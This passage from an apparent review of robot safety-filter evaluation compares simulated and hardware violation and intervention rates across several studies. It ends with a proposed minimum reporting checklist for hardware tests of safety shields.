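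The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles at the first position and 26.78% at the second. The arm started 28 cm from the box around the other switch at the first position but only 12 cm from it at the second, so the tool spent more time near the limit at the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. The intervention rate measured at one position would therefore have been a poor predictor of the rate at the other.

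Both percentages include the deliberate pushes, when interventions were necessary. The movement towards the permitted switch is a better test for over-blocking. At the first position, the filter changed no commands before the tool's closest approach to the target. At the second, it changed 46, 583 and 4 commands in three of the rounds. Some of these changes may have prevented contact with the other switch, and the study didn't estimate how many were unnecessary.

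The arm holds its position if no command passes the filter's checks. This happened 158 times on the robot but never in the nine simulated runs of the complete filter. Of these holds, 148 lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 s. The longest, at 61.38 s, began after the tool moved past the edge of the modelled box to a position that the filter's geometry check could not handle. The arm then stayed still, so the check kept failing until the operator requested a return to the starting pose. The simulation had exact geometry and joint positions, which may be why it never produced such a state. Engineers should report the longest hold as well as the average, because the average alone would not have revealed this fault.

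The definition of a violation also needs care, because the count depends on whether it uses the tool's commanded or measured position. The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 mm to a box, so it never broke the 5 cm rule. The real arm lagged slightly behind its commands. According to its joint sensors, it came as close as 49.04 mm and broke the rule in 20 samples. Both distances rely on the camera's model of the scene, so they can't be used to detect errors in that model.

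Liu and colleagues tested incorrect geometry only in simulation, using a different task in which the robot pressed a button with its finger. They rotated the panel by 5° without updating the filter's map. The robot went through all the phases of the task but never pressed the button, and it made no forbidden contact. After they updated the map, it pressed the button. Moving the panel by 30 mm did not prevent the press, even with the old map. The 5° error made the robot fail the task without committing a violation, so a test that counts only violations would record the run as a success. They ran each case only once, so a different rotation might still lead to contact.

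### Planned and actual violations

A filter that plans ahead can count the violations in its plans, but the robot's actual violations may differ. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a simulated Go2 walking among obstacles. Their filter simulates the robot's next few footsteps and searches for safer footholds if it predicts a collision.

With three rounds of optimization per plan, the best version of the filter averaged 9.1 planned violations and 28.6 actual ones over ten random seeds. The two counts use different units, so they do not show that the robot collided three times as often as planned. A planned violation is a planning step whose final plan still breaks the rule, and the filter plans about three times per second. An actual violation is a time step in which the robot touches an obstacle. If a time step is one cycle of the walking policy,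 which runs at 50 Hz, a single contact lasting 0.6 s counts as 30 actual violations but spans only about two planning steps.

When the number of optimization rounds increased from three to six, planned violations fell to 6.5 but actual violations rose to 45.8. Each plan took 639 ms to compute instead of 259 ms, so it was more out of date when the robot used it. An engineer who monitored only the filter's predictions would have concluded that the change made the robot safer.

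Shirwatkar and colleagues found that most actual violations occurred while a leg was swinging or when the walking policy took an extra step, even though the planned footholds were safe. They also ran the filter on a physical Go2 and reported that every run succeeded, but did not say how many runs they did or how many contacts occurred.

### Simulation and hardware rates

*Winning a Won Game* shows a similar contrast in the amount of evidence. Its filter has to let a Go2 jump a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The simulated test used 1,000 episodes for each of three filters:

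| Filter | Safe episodes | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only avoids failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Also aims to reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also aims to stay safe after landing | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the best filter's success rate is narrow, from 84.7% to 88.9%. The first filter was almost as safe but nearly always kept the robot from crossing, which the safety figures alone would not show.

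The paper does not report the number of trials for the hardware jump mentioned earlier, which used the best filter. One success in one trial would show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. It would also be weak evidence about which filter is better, because the second filter succeeded in 63.3% of its simulated episodes and would have had a good chance of producing the same demonstration.

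Chuang and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons in which both sides use similar measures and have known trial counts. The table shows their results for the rubber duck with motion capture.

| | Simulation, no filter | Simulation, filter | Robot, no filter | Robot, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 51,200 | 51,200 | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts with a drop | 9.1% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
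| Goals reached | 92.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| Average size of correction | – | 15.3% | – | 15.4% |

The correction was almost exactly the same size in simulation as on the robot, but the hand dropped the duck more often in simulation. The filter reduced the share of goals reached by less than one percentage point in simulation and by almost ten on the robot. Part of this gap may arise because the team trained three filters and deployed the one with the best simulated success, which probably inflated its simulated score. In a separate simulated comparison of design choices, three filters of this type reached an average of only 80.4% of goals at the same setting.

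The robot dropped the duck seven times without the filter and twice with it, numbers small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all four objects, drops fell from 16 to 4. If the filter had no effect and the drops were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

The team also tried three longer tasks with the depth camera. In one, the robot had to pick up the duck and place it upright, and it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. Picking up objects was far outside the filter's training, so its results on the original task did not carry over.

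Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a navigation shield on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. With the shield on, the robot had no collisions in 18 physical episodes. Without it, the collision rate was 27.8%, or 5 in 18 episodes. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases, so the shield prevented collisions but didn't help the robot complete more tasks. With only 18 episodes, the upper confidence limit on the shielded collision rate is still 15%.

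The shield was active in 7.8% of steps on the robot, while the simulated indoor tests reported override rates of 0.12% and 1.13%. These figures are not directly comparable because the simulated rates count replaced actions, whereas the hardware rate appears to count every step in which the shield checked an action, including those it left unchanged. The task also differed on the physical robot, which had no overhead view of the room.

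*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) uses a better design for such comparisons. It reports successes, collisions and timeouts for a four-legged robot over 100 trials per condition in simulation and 10 on hardware. Some unfiltered controllers collided in all ten hardware trials, so ten trials are enough to show a large improvement, though too few to establish a low collision rate.

Such a comparison can't include SLowRL, LEAP or the F1/10th test, because none of their papers clearly states a violation rate for the physical robot.

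### A minimum report

Kim and colleagues' survey of long-horizon robot manipulation found that safety evaluation is fragmented, with different studies measuring the safety of plans, safe task completion, failure detection or recovery. A hardware test of a shield would be much easier to compare with others if its report included at least:

- **The rule and the counting method:** what counts as a violation, which sensor detects it, and whether one long contact counts once or at every time step.
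- **The exposure:** the number of robots, episodes, control steps and hours in each condition, including failed and abandoned runs.
- **Violations as counts:** the number and severity of violations, with an upper confidence limit even when the count is zero. Emergency stops by the operator belong in a separate count, because they may have prevented violations.
- **A comparison without the shield:** matched trials from the same starting states, with soft obstacles if necessary.
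- **Interventions:** the rate per step and per episode, the size of the corrections, the longest hold, and the number of times the shield had no permitted action.
- **Task performance:** the success rate and the time taken by successful runs, with and without the shield.
- **Over-blocking:** the estimate, its denominator, the method used and the number of blocked actions examined.
- **The conditions:** the versions of the shield and policy, the model-error set, the speed, load, surface and measured delay, and every alarm from the model monitor.
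- **Simulated results:** the same measures in the same units, in separate columns from the hardware results.
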